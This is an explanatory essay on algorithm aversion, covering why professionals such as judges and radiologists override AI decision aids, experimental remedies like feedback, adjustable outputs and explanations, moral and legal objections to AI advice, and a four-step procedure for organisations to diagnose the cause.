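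### Why an override rate doesn't reveal its cause

The better and worse bail judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, so a court couldn't have told them apart from their override rates alone. A low override rate isn't necessarily a good sign, because a professional may agree with a tool out of habit or fear.

Changes over time in how often professionals override AI are just as ambiguous. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned that the tool was reliable. But each radiologist was also reading nearly twice as many scans a month, so they may have had less time to question its findings. Patient deaths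 didn't change, which doesn't show which explanation is right.

People also override tools for reasons unrelated to accuracy. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions across the United States, many of them officers who prepare risk scores for judges. They described moral, political and professional reasons for interfering with the scores.

Override rates don't capture all of this interference. Virginia's risk tool scores defendants partly on whether they work at least 20 hours a week, and one officer told Riley that he counted informal jobs even if the person paid no tax on the income. An officer who reads the rule more strictly could give the same defendant a higher score. If either officer then accepted the tool's recommendation, the records would show no override.

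## What reduces distrust, and what that shows about its cause

If people start to accept AI advice after a change, the change is a clue to why they rejected it before. For example, if a hospital shows its radiologists that a tool finds more cancers than they do, and they then begin to follow its advice, this suggests they had underestimated the tool.

But the figures could have worked in another way. A radiologist who already thought the tool was accurate may have ignored it because she feared a lawsuit, and the figures gave her evidence to show a court. A remedy is therefore better evidence about the cause if it changes only one thing and researchers record what people believe as well as what they do. A failed remedy is also informative, because if the radiologist believes the figures and still ignores the tool, her objection probably isn't about accuracy.

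A remedy can also make people follow more advice without making them better at choosing which advice to follow. That helps if the tool is usually right when they disagree with it, and hurts if it is usually wrong.

### How much the remedies achieve

*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion. The average effect was small, at 0.23 standard deviations, and about the same size as the average aversion to AI that Zehnle and colleagues found.

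Changes to the setting in which people used the algorithm worked best, with an average effect of 0.55. Capogrosso and colleagues see promise in telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, or in presenting the task as more objective. Neither makes the algorithm more accurate, so either could reduce distrust of a bad tool as easily as of a good one.

They also show little about the cause of distrust. A doctor who hears that most of her colleagues find a tool useful may conclude that it is accurate, that using it is proper, or that nobody will think less of her for using it.

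### Showing the record and giving feedback

If people underestimate the AI, information about its accuracy should help. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) cites research in which accuracy figures significantly increased trust, while making the model easier to interpret had no robust effect. But figures often aren't enough. Danish physicians discounted an AI tool even though they had read its accuracy, and people who watched a model outperform them became less willing to bet on it.

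Some people may accept the figures but expect the human to improve and the algorithm to keep making the same mistakes. In seven studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people assume algorithms can't learn from their mistakes, and that aversion to an algorithm falls when people see evidence that it does learn. Because this remedy targets one specific belief, its success is better evidence about the cause of distrust than the success of a general campaign to promote AI would be. The belief is about accuracy, since an algorithm that learns should make fewer mistakes in future.

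Practice with feedback lets people learn for themselves how often an AI is right. In the chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants followed good advice more often than bad only if they learned the correct answer after each conversation. They relied heavily on the chatbots from the start and did so less only after seeing them make mistakes, so feedback helped mostly by making them rely less on the bad chatbots.

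Participants in one experiment had little distrust of chatbots to overcome. They followed chatbots 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, and a good record increased reliance on the chatbots more than on the humans. The human advisers were other participants, though, so the result doesn't show how people would treat an expert.

Most studies give people no chance to learn in this way. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI. The typical study had one session of about 30 tasks and no practice, and only 10 of the 74 gave feedback on the correct answers. Laboratory experiments may therefore underestimate how well professionals could learn to use a tool, at least in jobs where they find out what happened to their patients or clients.

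### Letting people adjust the output

The best-known remedy is to give people some control over the result. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict real high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Participants could use their own forecasts or a statistical model's, and they earned more money for accurate forecasts. They all knew the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

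The researchers varied how much people who chose to use the model could change its forecasts. The first experiment had 288 participants in a laboratory, and the second had 816 online.

| Experiment | Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | None | 32% |
| Laboratory | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Laboratory | Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% |
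| Online | None | 47% |
| Online | Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Online | Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Online | Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

Doubts about accuracy can't easily explain this pattern. Moving a forecast by two percentiles does almost nothing to correct a model with an average error of 17.5, yet nearly as many people chose the model when they could move its forecasts by two percentiles as when they could move them by ten. Participants who were allowed to move the forecasts by up to two percentiles moved them by only 1.33 on average. The option to adjust also made no notable difference to how accurate people thought the model was, at least in these two experiments.

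The participants seem to have wanted some control over the outcome, but not much. In a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were also more willing to use another person's forecasts if they could modify them, so the desire for control isn't specific to machines.

A third experiment tested whether the effect lasts after people have used the model and seen their results. 818 people made ten forecasts with the model. Some had to use its forecasts unchanged, some could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and some could adjust them freely. They then learned how they had done and chose a method for ten more forecasts. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied, had a higher opinion of it relative to themselves, and were more likely to use it again. So control can change beliefs about accuracy as well as behaviour. If staff rate a tool as more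 accurate after their manager lets them adjust its output, that doesn't show that low accuracy was their original complaint.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, found the same effect of control in a preregistered experiment in which 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in another paper called *Overcoming algorithm aversion*, only partly reproduced the effect, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

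The finding better explains why people prefer decision support to automated decisions than why professionals ignore decision support. A radiologist who can reject every mark the software makes on a mammogram already has more control than any participant in the table.

Her employer might consider limiting that control instead. In the third experiment, people who could adjust the model's forecasts by only 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those who could adjust them freely, and they made better forecasts in the second round. But the model used the same facts the participants saw. In child welfare, a similar limit could have stopped workers from correcting the risk scores that a software fault had made wrong.

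### Accepting more advice, or choosing it better

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, can show whether a remedy improves people's choices or only makes them more willing to accept advice. It uses two rates:

- *H*, the share of correct advice that a person accepts
- *F*, the share of wrong advice that she accepts

The function *z* converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Two formulas then separate her ability from her general tendency:

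ability to tell good advice from bad: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

general tendency to reject advice: *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Suppose a doctor accepts 75% of correct advice and 25% of wrong advice. Her *d′* is 0.67 + 0.67, or about 1.35, and her *c* is 0. After a campaign to promote the tool, she accepts 90% of correct advice and 47% of wrong advice. Her *c* has fallen to −0.60, which means she is more willing to accept advice, but her *d′* is still about 1.35, so she is no better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

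Whether she now makes better decisions depends on how accurate the tool is. If the questions have yes-or-no answers, she is right whenever she accepts correct advice or rejects wrong advice. In that case, if the tool is right 80% of the time, her accuracy rises from 75% to about 83%. If it is right only half the time, her accuracy falls to about 72%. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly concludes that a tendency to accept advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can do harm when it is less accurate.

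Overall accuracy can hide such a shift. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people performed about equally well with different kinds of AI support, but AI that recommended an answer led them, including the experts, to decide on weaker evidence.

*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) used signal detection to test whether a warning helps. In four small experiments, 131 people classified either abstract shapes or real and fake images, first alone and then with advice that they thought came from an AI. The advice's accuracy started at about 90%, fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks of 24 images, and then returned to 90%. The researchers told all participants that the AI was good but fallible, and told about half of them to also stay cautious and trust their intuition about possible errors.

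The warning made almost no difference. The last two columns below apply the formulas to the combined results of each group:

| Instructions | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the AI | 85.9% | 46.0% | 1.17 | −0.49 |
| Use the AI but stay cautious | 85.1% | 44.2% | 1.19 | −0.45 |

These rates count any answer that matched the AI's, including answers people would have given anyway. Peters and Scharlau allowed for this by comparing each person's results with and without advice. The cautious group gained slightly less from correct advice, while wrong advice harmed both groups about equally.

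Chatbots carry similar disclaimers, and this result suggests that a single warning at the start may have little effect. Peters and Scharlau cite another experiment in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen did reduce overreliance. But people still can't tell from a general warning which advice is wrong.

AI systems might reduce distrust by reporting how confident they are. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that people can make better decisions with a less accurate AI if its confidence is a better guide to when it is right. Reporting confidence would address a real limitation, that users can't predict the tool's mistakes, instead of persuading them to overlook it.

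### Explanations

Many professionals complain that they can't see how AI reaches its conclusions. If hidden reasoning causes their distrust, explaining the reasoning should reduce it. Bohlen and colleagues tested this by showing some participants graphs of how temperature, time of day and other factors affected the model's predictions. These participants were only slightly more likely than the others to choose the model, and the difference could have been due to chance. Being able to adjust the predictions affected participants' choices more than seeing the graphs did.

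Explanations may help more when people can check them against results. Berger and colleagues compared people working with AI to the better of the two working alone. People with AI did 0.31 standard deviations worse in studies that provided explanations but no feedback, and 0.30 better in studies that provided both, although the uncertainty range for the second estimate included zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the results.

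Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) investigated how explanations might do harm in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, and then to reconsider after seeing an AI's answer. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to that answer. The original model was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered its inputs so that it was right only half the time. Nobody received feedback. On average, participants followed the AI from a wrong answer to a correct one 0.6 times and from a correct answer to a wrong one 1.0 times, so they would have done better without it.

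Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was, and how far it was responsible for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues propose that transparency has opposing effects. It can help people notice faulty reasoning, but it can also make the AI seem competent and make the decision feel like the AI's responsibility, which gives people less reason to check. Their statistical model estimates how strongly perceived transparency was linked to harmful switches by each route:

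| Route | Calculation | Link to harmful switches |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 | +0.211 |
| Through the AI's perceived responsibility | 0.664 × 0.327 | +0.217 |
| Total | | +0.173 |

The total for beneficial switches was almost identical, at 0.174. People who found the AI more transparent therefore seem to have accepted more advice, both good and bad, without getting better at telling the two apart.

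The evidence that the explanations caused harm is much weaker. The study randomized only whether people saw explanations, and those who did made slightly more harmful switches (a correlation of 0.105, which could be chance). The rest of the model relies on ratings that people gave after finishing the task. Someone who had often followed the AI might have rated it competent and responsible to justify having done so.

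Still, the proposed role of responsibility is relevant to professionals who fear blame. An explanation might persuade a doctor to follow a tool because it gives her something to cite if the advice turns out wrong. Her increased reliance wouldn't show that she had previously ignored the tool because she didn't understand it.

### A person who can review the decision

*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) describes human intervention as review by someone with the competence and authority to change an algorithm's output. The European Union's data protection law includes human intervention as a safeguard against fully automated decisions.

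This remedy seems to address legitimacy as well as accuracy for the people a decision affects, since job seekers valued an appeal about equally whether the hiring system made few or many mistakes. Its effect on professionals is less clear, because a professional using decision support can already change the output. A second reviewer might still make her more willing to follow the AI, but perhaps only because the reviewer would share the blame for a mistake.

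### Whether familiarity wears distrust away

Aversion to AI is weaker in recent experiments than in older ones, but the two sets of experiments tested different people. Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in public perception of AI in healthcare after exposure to ChatGPT*, surveyed the same 5,899 Danes in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and again in 2024, when 20% had used ChatGPT. Both surveys asked whether the benefits of AI in healthcare outweigh the risks.

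| Answer | People who had used ChatGPT by 2024 | People who had not |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh risks | 62% in 2022, 56% in 2024 | 35% in 2022, 29% in 2024 |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 2.7% in 2022, 7.2% in 2024 | 3.5% in 2022, 6.6% in 2024 |
| Don't know | 19% in 2022, 17% in 2024 | 43% in 2022, 45% in 2024 |

Both groups became more negative. The users were more positive than the other group in 2024, but they had already been more positive before they tried ChatGPT, so comparing the groups only in 2024 would have greatly exaggerated the effect of using it.

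Using ChatGPT seems to have helped undecided people form an opinion. Among those who were unsure in 2022, 29% of users and 14% of non-users later thought the benefits were greater than the risks. But users were also more likely to decide the risks were greater, at 12% compared with 7%. People chose whether to use ChatGPT, so curiosity or confidence with technology could explain some of these differences. The participants were 65 years old on average, about half had diabetes, and only 13% of the users used ChatGPT often. We can learn little from their answers about how a doctor's reliance on a diagnostic tool changes after months of use.

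People's experiences with AI probably affect their trust more than how long they have used it. Peters and Scharlau asked their participants about trust five times during the task. Trust didn't clearly fall when the AI's accuracy dropped from 90% to 75%, but it did after the drops to 60% and 45%. When accuracy returned to 90%, the participants' performance recovered, but their trust did not. Doctors might likewise still distrust a faulty tool after their hospital fixed it, even if they had gone back to using its advice as before.

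## Whether distrust that ignores accuracy is a mistake

Some people would object to an AI tool even if it were always right, so accuracy figures, practice and better software won't change their minds. Whether they are mistaken depends on what advice is for. Experiments can't settle that question, but surveys can show how common these objections are and how firmly people hold them.

### People who would object to a safe and useful AI

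The main evidence comes from *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by the psychologist Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues. They analysed 69,890 US news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found roughly as much moral language about AI as about vaccines and genetically modified organisms. Moral language about AI surged after the launch of products such as ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E.

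They then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Each use was opposed by only a minority, from 6% for the least controversial to 44% for the most. But most opponents showed consequence insensitivity, meaning they would still object if the AI proved safe and beneficial. Most also thought that using AI in this way a little was as wrong as doing so a lot, and that it would be wrong even in a society that accepted it.

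In an early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most opponents of AI art, AI companions and legal AI disregarded risks and benefits, but this was not true of opponents of chatbots, the fourth application. Legal AI is the closest of the four to professional decision support. If just over half of opponents disregard risks and benefits, they make up about 3% of the public for the least controversial use and 22% for the most controversial.

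Moralisation also predicted how much people used AI. Some participants returned 75 or 573 days later for a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. Those who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation used it 42% less. The researchers couldn't assign moral views at random, so some of the difference may come from those people's doubts about accuracy. The participants were members of the public, and a doctor with the same feelings might act differently when a patient's health was at stake.

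### Whether people mean it

Researchers had already measured consequence insensitivity in studies of GM food. *Absolute Opposition to GM*, the supplement to one of these studies, lists the questions, adapted from Baron and Spranca (1997). Participants said whether they opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and whether it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". The researchers classed anyone who said yes to both as absolutely opposed.

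By this measure, *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) found that 64% of Americans opposed GM food and 71% of those opponents did so absolutely. In later surveys reported in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025), 81% of opponents in the United States, 87% in Germany and 93% in France opposed it regardless of the consequences.

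Such high figures might mean that the question is poor. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, point out that people who think GM food causes cancer are being asked to imagine that it doesn't, and many can't. They also re-analysed the 2016 data and found that absolute opponents who saw more risk wanted much stricter regulation, which we wouldn't expect if they ignored consequences. The link was stronger among absolute opponents (a standardised coefficient of 0.56) than among other participants (0.41). This isn't decisive, since someone who objects on principle may exaggerate the risks to support her position.

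*Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?* provides better evidence from five studies. Most apparent absolutists either misunderstood the question or couldn't give a valid answer to it. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who couldn't answer it, almost no absolutists remained. Most opponents were willing to welcome GM food in an imagined world where it was safe and useful.

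Yoel Inbar, who co-wrote both the 2016 paper and the AI study, has also found that people are more flexible than they claim. In *Mitigating consequence insensitivity for genetically engineered crops*, Inbar and Waldhof (2022) surveyed 3,025 Germans. When questioned further, people who had called risks and benefits irrelevant often gave answers inconsistent with an unconditional ban. Inbar and Waldhof concluded that this claim of irrelevance expresses a strong moral belief and shouldn't be taken literally.

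The same is probably true of AI. A doctor who says she would never let a machine influence a diagnosis, however accurate it was, may be expressing how strongly she feels rather than predicting what she would do after seeing it save a patient. The 42% difference suggests that the feeling matters, but the difference was a reduction in use, not a refusal.

Even so, accuracy figures may be the wrong way to answer her. In a 2019 talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin reported that moral opposition to genetically engineered food responded specifically to moral counterarguments.

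### One objection or many

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also tested whether people object to each use of AI for its own reasons, such as wrongful convictions in the case of legal AI or artists losing income in the case of AI art. People who objected to one application tended to object to the rest, and a statistical model with a single underlying factor fitted the answers best. Opponents typically gave practical reasons, but the researchers think they came up with these after an initial moral reaction.

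A defendant may be entitled to a hearing before a human judge, which could justify objecting to even accurate AI judges. But AI art has no defendant, so if a person condemns AI judges and AI art equally, the right to a hearing can't be her whole reason.

However, finding a shared factor doesn't establish its cause. People might distrust the companies that make all these products, or think that AI is unreliable at everything, and either belief would make their answers correlate across products. The range from 6% to 44% also shows that people distinguish between applications.

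### The argument from better outcomes

The case that such distrust is an error runs as follows:

1. The purpose of advice is to help the professional make a better decision for the person affected.
2. When she and the tool disagree, the tool is more often right, and she can't tell which cases are the exceptions.
3. If she ignores the tool because it is a machine, she will therefore make more wrong decisions.
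4. Those decisions harm other people, and her dislike of machines is not a good enough reason to harm them.

Distrust that ignores accuracy can cause many avoidable errors. A doctor who gets 80% of diagnoses right and ignores a tool that gets 90% right will misdiagnose 20 patients in every 100 instead of 10. A patient who refuses AI for her own care accepts that risk for herself, but a doctor who refuses it imposes the risk on patients who may never know that the tool gave a different diagnosis.

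The argument applies only where the second premise is true, so it gives no reason to follow a tool that fails in local clinics, or to ignore information that the professional has and the tool lacks. A professional can also be right by luck. If she ignores all AI on principle and her hospital's tool is bad, her patients benefit, but her distrust isn't warranted, because she would ignore a good replacement too.

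### Decisions where accuracy is not the only aim

The second premise holds only if the decision has a right answer against which accuracy can be measured. A risk score predicts whether a defendant will be rearrested, but a judge must also decide how much punishment the defendant deserves. A more accurate prediction doesn't settle that question, and no later event will show whether the judge answered it correctly.

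The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises four experiments by Simon Myers and Jim Everett with 2,604 participants. Participants trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones who gave the same advice. Even when they agreed with the AI's decision, they expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human. They also expected AI to favour the greater good at some individuals' expense, and trusted both human and AI advisers less for doing so. Their distrust therefore partly reflects a prediction about the AI's values. That prediction could be mistaken, but accuracy figures for a medical or legal tool wouldn't correct it.

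Critics of the first premise say that people are sometimes owed more than a correct decision. The philosopher John Danaher makes this argument about government in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), using "algocracy" to mean rule by algorithm. He adapts an older objection to rule by experts, that knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to be in charge. On this view, public decisions are legitimate only if people can understand and take part in them, and a system that nobody can follow prevents this even when its results are good. Danaher doubts that societies can solve the problem either by resisting such systems or by finding ways for humans to keep up with them.

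People can also object to AI on grounds of dignity. *Dehumanization risks associated with artificial intelligence use* (Dang and Liu, 2026) reviews research in which people felt that AI treated them as objects, including patients diagnosed by an AI health app. An accurate diagnosis doesn't remove that feeling. But the feeling alone doesn't show that the app wronged them, and an overworked doctor can leave a patient feeling the same way.

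In law, these concerns have led to proposals for a right to a human decision. The legal scholar Aziz Huq examined the idea in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and considered four possible grounds for it:

- Human decisions might be more accurate across the population.
- People have an interest in taking part in decisions about them and in receiving reasons.
- The state may owe each person a reasoned decision about their own case.
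- Machine decisions might have bad effects on others.

Huq concluded that none of these justifies a general right to a human decision, because humans also make mistakes, give poor reasons and treat people as members of a group. He proposed instead a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, which would let people challenge a system for being inaccurate or discriminatory.

Huq argues persuasively against a general right to a human decision, but his argument does not rule out narrower rights. For example, a person facing prison might have a right to a human judge even if someone disputing a parking fine does not.

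### When a professional keeps the final say

Most of these objections are to automated decisions. For example, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) measured principled opposition to autonomous weapons by asking people whether they agreed with three statements, including one that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. A doctor could fully agree with that statement and still consult a diagnostic tool, because she would still control the decision.

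People's attitudes also vary with the role AI plays. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 participants considered using AI either to check whether people had followed moral rules or to make moral decisions. The average preference for AI was 46.9 for checking and 34.5 for deciding, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

The objections fare differently once a professional makes the decision:

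| What the person may be owed | AI decides alone | A professional decides with AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who answers for the decision | Missing, unless a person takes responsibility for the system | Provided, if she is really free to disagree |
| A hearing | Missing, unless there is an appeal | Provided, if she listens and it can change her decision |
| Reasons | Missing, if the system can't be explained | Only partly provided, if an unexplained score changed her mind |
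| A say in what the system predicts and why | Often missing | Often still missing |

The lack of reasons is the most serious problem for an individual decision. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 10% chance of reoffending, and she detains people only when the chance is above 20%. An AI risk score raises her estimate to 30%, so she detains him. Without the score, she would have released him. If she can't explain the score, she can't tell him why he is in jail, and he can't show her that the score is wrong.

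A judge could give a defendant a reason by telling him that 30 in every 100 people with his score reoffended. He could then try to show that he differs from those people, though he would have to guess which differences matter. A simple checklist like Kentucky's avoids much of this problem, because the judge can read him the points that make up his score. The problem is therefore a good objection to letting an unexplained score decide who goes to jail, but not to AI advice in general.

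The case for requiring software to be fully explainable is even weaker in medicine. Doctors act on laboratory results without being able to explain every step of the test, and a patient with a blood clot needs treatment more than a full account of how the software found the clot. Her doctor still owes her an explanation of the diagnosis and her options, and can give one.

A human signature doesn't guarantee any of this. If a judge has five minutes for each case and accepts every recommendation, the decision is human only formally, and the objections to automated decisions still fully apply. But if this is the worry, the remedy is to give the judge more time and real freedom to disagree. Refusing to look at the score would also keep her independent, but she would lose any useful information it contains.

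One objection applies to any use of AI that influences the outcome. According to *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority*, an article in the BYU Law Review, the more a court uses AI, the less people perceive its ruling as law and respond to it as law. If so, a court that used AI to make its rulings more accurate could find that people respected them less. This is a prediction about behaviour, so its supporters should drop the objection if it proves false. The EU budget experiment gives some reason to doubt it, because people rated politicians advised by an algorithm almost as highly as politicians alone on most measures.

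### Whether software is something to trust

Another reply is that trust is the wrong attitude towards software, however accurate it is. When we trust a doctor, we expect her to care about our interests and to feel bound by her commitments, and we can blame her if she lets us down. Software can't have commitments or deserve blame. In *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (2020), the philosopher Joshua Hatherley argues that people can rely on AI systems but can't trust them. Other critics add that talk of "trustworthy AI" helps companies look ethical without being so.

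Some philosophers defend a less demanding kind of trust. Philip Nickel argues that trusting a medical AI means giving it discretion over a medical question, such as a diagnosis. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that doctors can be justified in trusting a system whose workings they can't see, given enough evidence that it is reliable. This evidence includes how developers tested the system, whether it handles unusual inputs, its past successes and failures, and what experts know about the subject.

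This disagreement is mostly about the meaning of trust. People don't trust a thermometer in Hatherley's sense either, but a nurse who ignored an accurate one for that reason would be making a mistake. If software can't be trusted in this sense, a professional should ask how reliable it is and place any trust in the people who built, tested and bought it, but that isn't a reason to give its advice less weight than its reliability justifies.

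### Principle and professional status

Appeals to legitimacy can also protect the people who make them. A rule that a trained human must make every decision guarantees such people work and authority. A doctor who says that patients are owed a human diagnosis may sincerely believe it, but she also benefits if others agree. This self-interest is broader than the fear that colleagues will think less of her for using AI, because it concerns the standing of her whole profession.

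One test of such distrust is whether the person accepts the same demands on her own work. A judge who rejects a risk score because nobody can question it should be willing to give full reasons for her own predictions and let others check how often they were right. If she resists this, her concern is probably not with reasons. Another test is whether the people she claims to protect share her objection. Patients who know how accurate a tool is might prefer their doctor to use it, and the doctor could then hardly claim to be ignoring it for their sake.

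Self-interest doesn't make an argument wrong, so the argument has to be assessed separately from the person making it. Lawyers benefit from the right to a lawyer, but defendants still need one. Likewise, if defendants are owed a hearing, they are owed it whatever the judge's motives for defending it.

### Whether a principled objection can be reasonable

The moralisation study's co-authors have argued about whether such objections are reasonable. One thinks people should moralise as little as possible, and that when they do, their views should respond to evidence. He or she accepts that some rules should hold regardless of consequences, but warns that such rules can lead people into serious error, as when majorities condemn homosexuality whatever the evidence.

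In *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), Oldemburgo de Mello is more concerned that critics will withdraw from the debate. She doesn't want them to give up their moral views. She points out that AI companies have money and lobbyists, while the critics have little power and are easy to dismiss when their facts are wrong. In a follow-up essay, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), she grants that a principled objection to AI could be reasonable, then examines whether such an objection holds up against the evidence on AI and the psychology of moral conviction.

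Ignoring consequences is sometimes reasonable. Most people would refuse to punish an innocent man even if it prevented several crimes, and few would call this irrational. But they can point to the innocent man as the person wronged. Someone who rejects accurate AI advice on principle also needs to say whom its use would wrong. In court, that may be a defendant jailed on an unexplained score, who can't contest it. It is much harder to identify anyone wronged when a doctor looks at an accurate AI result before making a diagnosis, and the patient may be harmed if the doctor ignores it.

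Suppose both sides agree that the tool is right more often than the professional when the two differ, that she is free to overrule it, and that the person affected gets a hearing and the reasons she can give. Let *b* be the number of extra wrong decisions per 100 if she ignores the tool, and let *v* be the largest number worth accepting to keep a machine from influencing the decision. Ignoring the tool is a mistake if *b* is greater than *v*, and the two sides disagree about *v*.

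On the argument from better outcomes, avoiding AI isn't worth any loss of accuracy. Someone who objects to AI whatever the consequences would accept any loss, and many people are probably somewhere in between. The job seekers surveyed by Wang and colleagues valued having a human make the decision about as much as 20 fewer wrongful rejections per 100 qualified applicants. But they were comparing human decisions with automated ones, and with decision support a human already makes the decision. People still dispute whether avoiding AI is worth any loss of accuracy in that case, and whether the professional may decide how much loss to accept when others will bear the mistakes.

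## How an organisation can tell the causes apart

An organisation whose staff ignore an AI tool has to find out why before it can choose a remedy. Training won't help if the tool is bad, and a better tool won't help if staff are afraid of being sued. Usage figures alone can't settle the matter, because every one of these causes can produce the same low figure. A procedure in four steps can narrow it down:

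1. Measure how accurate the tool is on local cases, especially those where it disagrees with staff.
2. Work out how often staff should follow it in those cases.
3. Measure how often they do.
4. Change one suspected cause at a time, and see whether staff move closer to the benchmark.

The inquiry may end after steps 1 and 2 if they show that the tool is usually wrong when it disagrees with staff. In that case, staff are right to ignore it, and their distrust needs no further explanation.

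### Local accuracy and the benchmark

Many organisations skip step 1. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites research in which only 61% of 2,425 US hospitals that used predictive models checked the models' accuracy locally. As an example of the risk, it describes a model that the software company Epic sold for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an outside test, the model scored far below its advertised performance, at 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

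A hospital can measure accuracy safely by running the tool silently on real cases, without showing staff its answers. Experts who don't know which answer came from the tool can then review the disagreements between the tool and staff. Where possible, the hospital should also check what happened to the patients, using outcomes that it records whatever the staff decided. Otherwise it will have the same problem as the bail courts, which never see how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

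The following example is constructed. A hospital's radiologists and its tool give opposite yes-or-no answers on 100 scans, and the review finds:

| Type of scan | Disagreements | Tool right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70 | 56 | 14 |
| Patient has had surgery | 30 | 9 | 21 |

If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the radiologists should follow the tool on routine scans and keep their own answer on scans taken after surgery. The benchmark is therefore to follow the tool in 70% of disagreements, though the tool is right in only 65% of them.

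Guo and colleagues recommend measuring mistakes by how much they worsen results, because a gap in the follow rate can be serious or trivial. A radiologist who always followed the tool would be correct on 65 of the 100 scans. One who met the benchmark by following it on the right 70 scans would be correct on 77. But one who followed it on 70 scans picked at random would also meet the benchmark, yet be correct on only about 56, fewer than if she had always followed the tool. If the tool and the radiologists were equally good on every type of scan, any follow rate would give the same results and the hospital would not need to worry about it.

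The benchmark will be too high if the radiologists know useful things that aren't in the review. The hospital can test this by checking how often they are right when they overrule the tool on routine scans. Random overrides would be right about 20% of the time (14 out of 70). If the radiologists are right half the time, the hospital should find out what they know before it asks them to defer more.

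### Measuring actual use

A radiologist who agrees with the tool may have reached the same answer alone, so the hospital should record her first judgement and count how often she switches to the tool's answer.

If recording first judgements would slow the work too much, an organisation can use a comparison group instead. *Beyond AI advice* used this method for data without first judgements. Suppose 40% of doctors who read a scan without the tool disagree with its answer, but only 30% of those who see the answer do. Disagreement has then fallen by 10 of the 40 percentage points, so the estimated follow rate is 25%.

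Clicks are harder to interpret. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who trusted an AI system less made more use of the evidence behind its advice. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A manager who saw heavy use of an "evidence" button could easily think users were enthusiastic when they were checking advice they distrusted.

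The hospital should also track responses to correct and incorrect advice separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), changes to how an AI presented its advice raised the share of appropriate responses from 61.8% to 66.9%. The share rose because participants agreed with the AI more often and the AI was right 75% of the time. They showed no detectable improvement at correcting its mistakes.

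Because monitoring can itself make staff rely on the tool less, the hospital should keep individual figures away from anyone who evaluates them.

### Changing one cause at a time

A hospital that makes several changes at once, as Penda Health did, can't tell which of them worked. To learn the cause, it should change one thing for a randomly chosen half of its staff or teams and keep the same version of the tool throughout.

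| What the hospital changes | Result, and the explanation it supports | What else could cause that result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff see the tool's validated local record | They follow more advice, so they had underestimated the tool | The record gives them something to cite if a patient sues |
| The same advice carries a specialist's name instead of the AI label | They follow the specialist more, so they object to AI as a source | They think specialists are more accurate, or the AI label is merely unfamiliar |
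| Colleagues and managers can no longer see who switched | They follow more advice, so they feared for their reputation | They take less care when nobody is watching |
| The hospital accepts liability when staff follow the tool in good faith | They follow more advice, so they feared being sued | They feel less responsible, or take the offer as a sign that the tool is accurate |
| Patients can have another doctor review the decision | Staff follow more advice, so they doubted that it was fair to use the tool without a review | They expect the reviewer to catch mistakes or share the blame |

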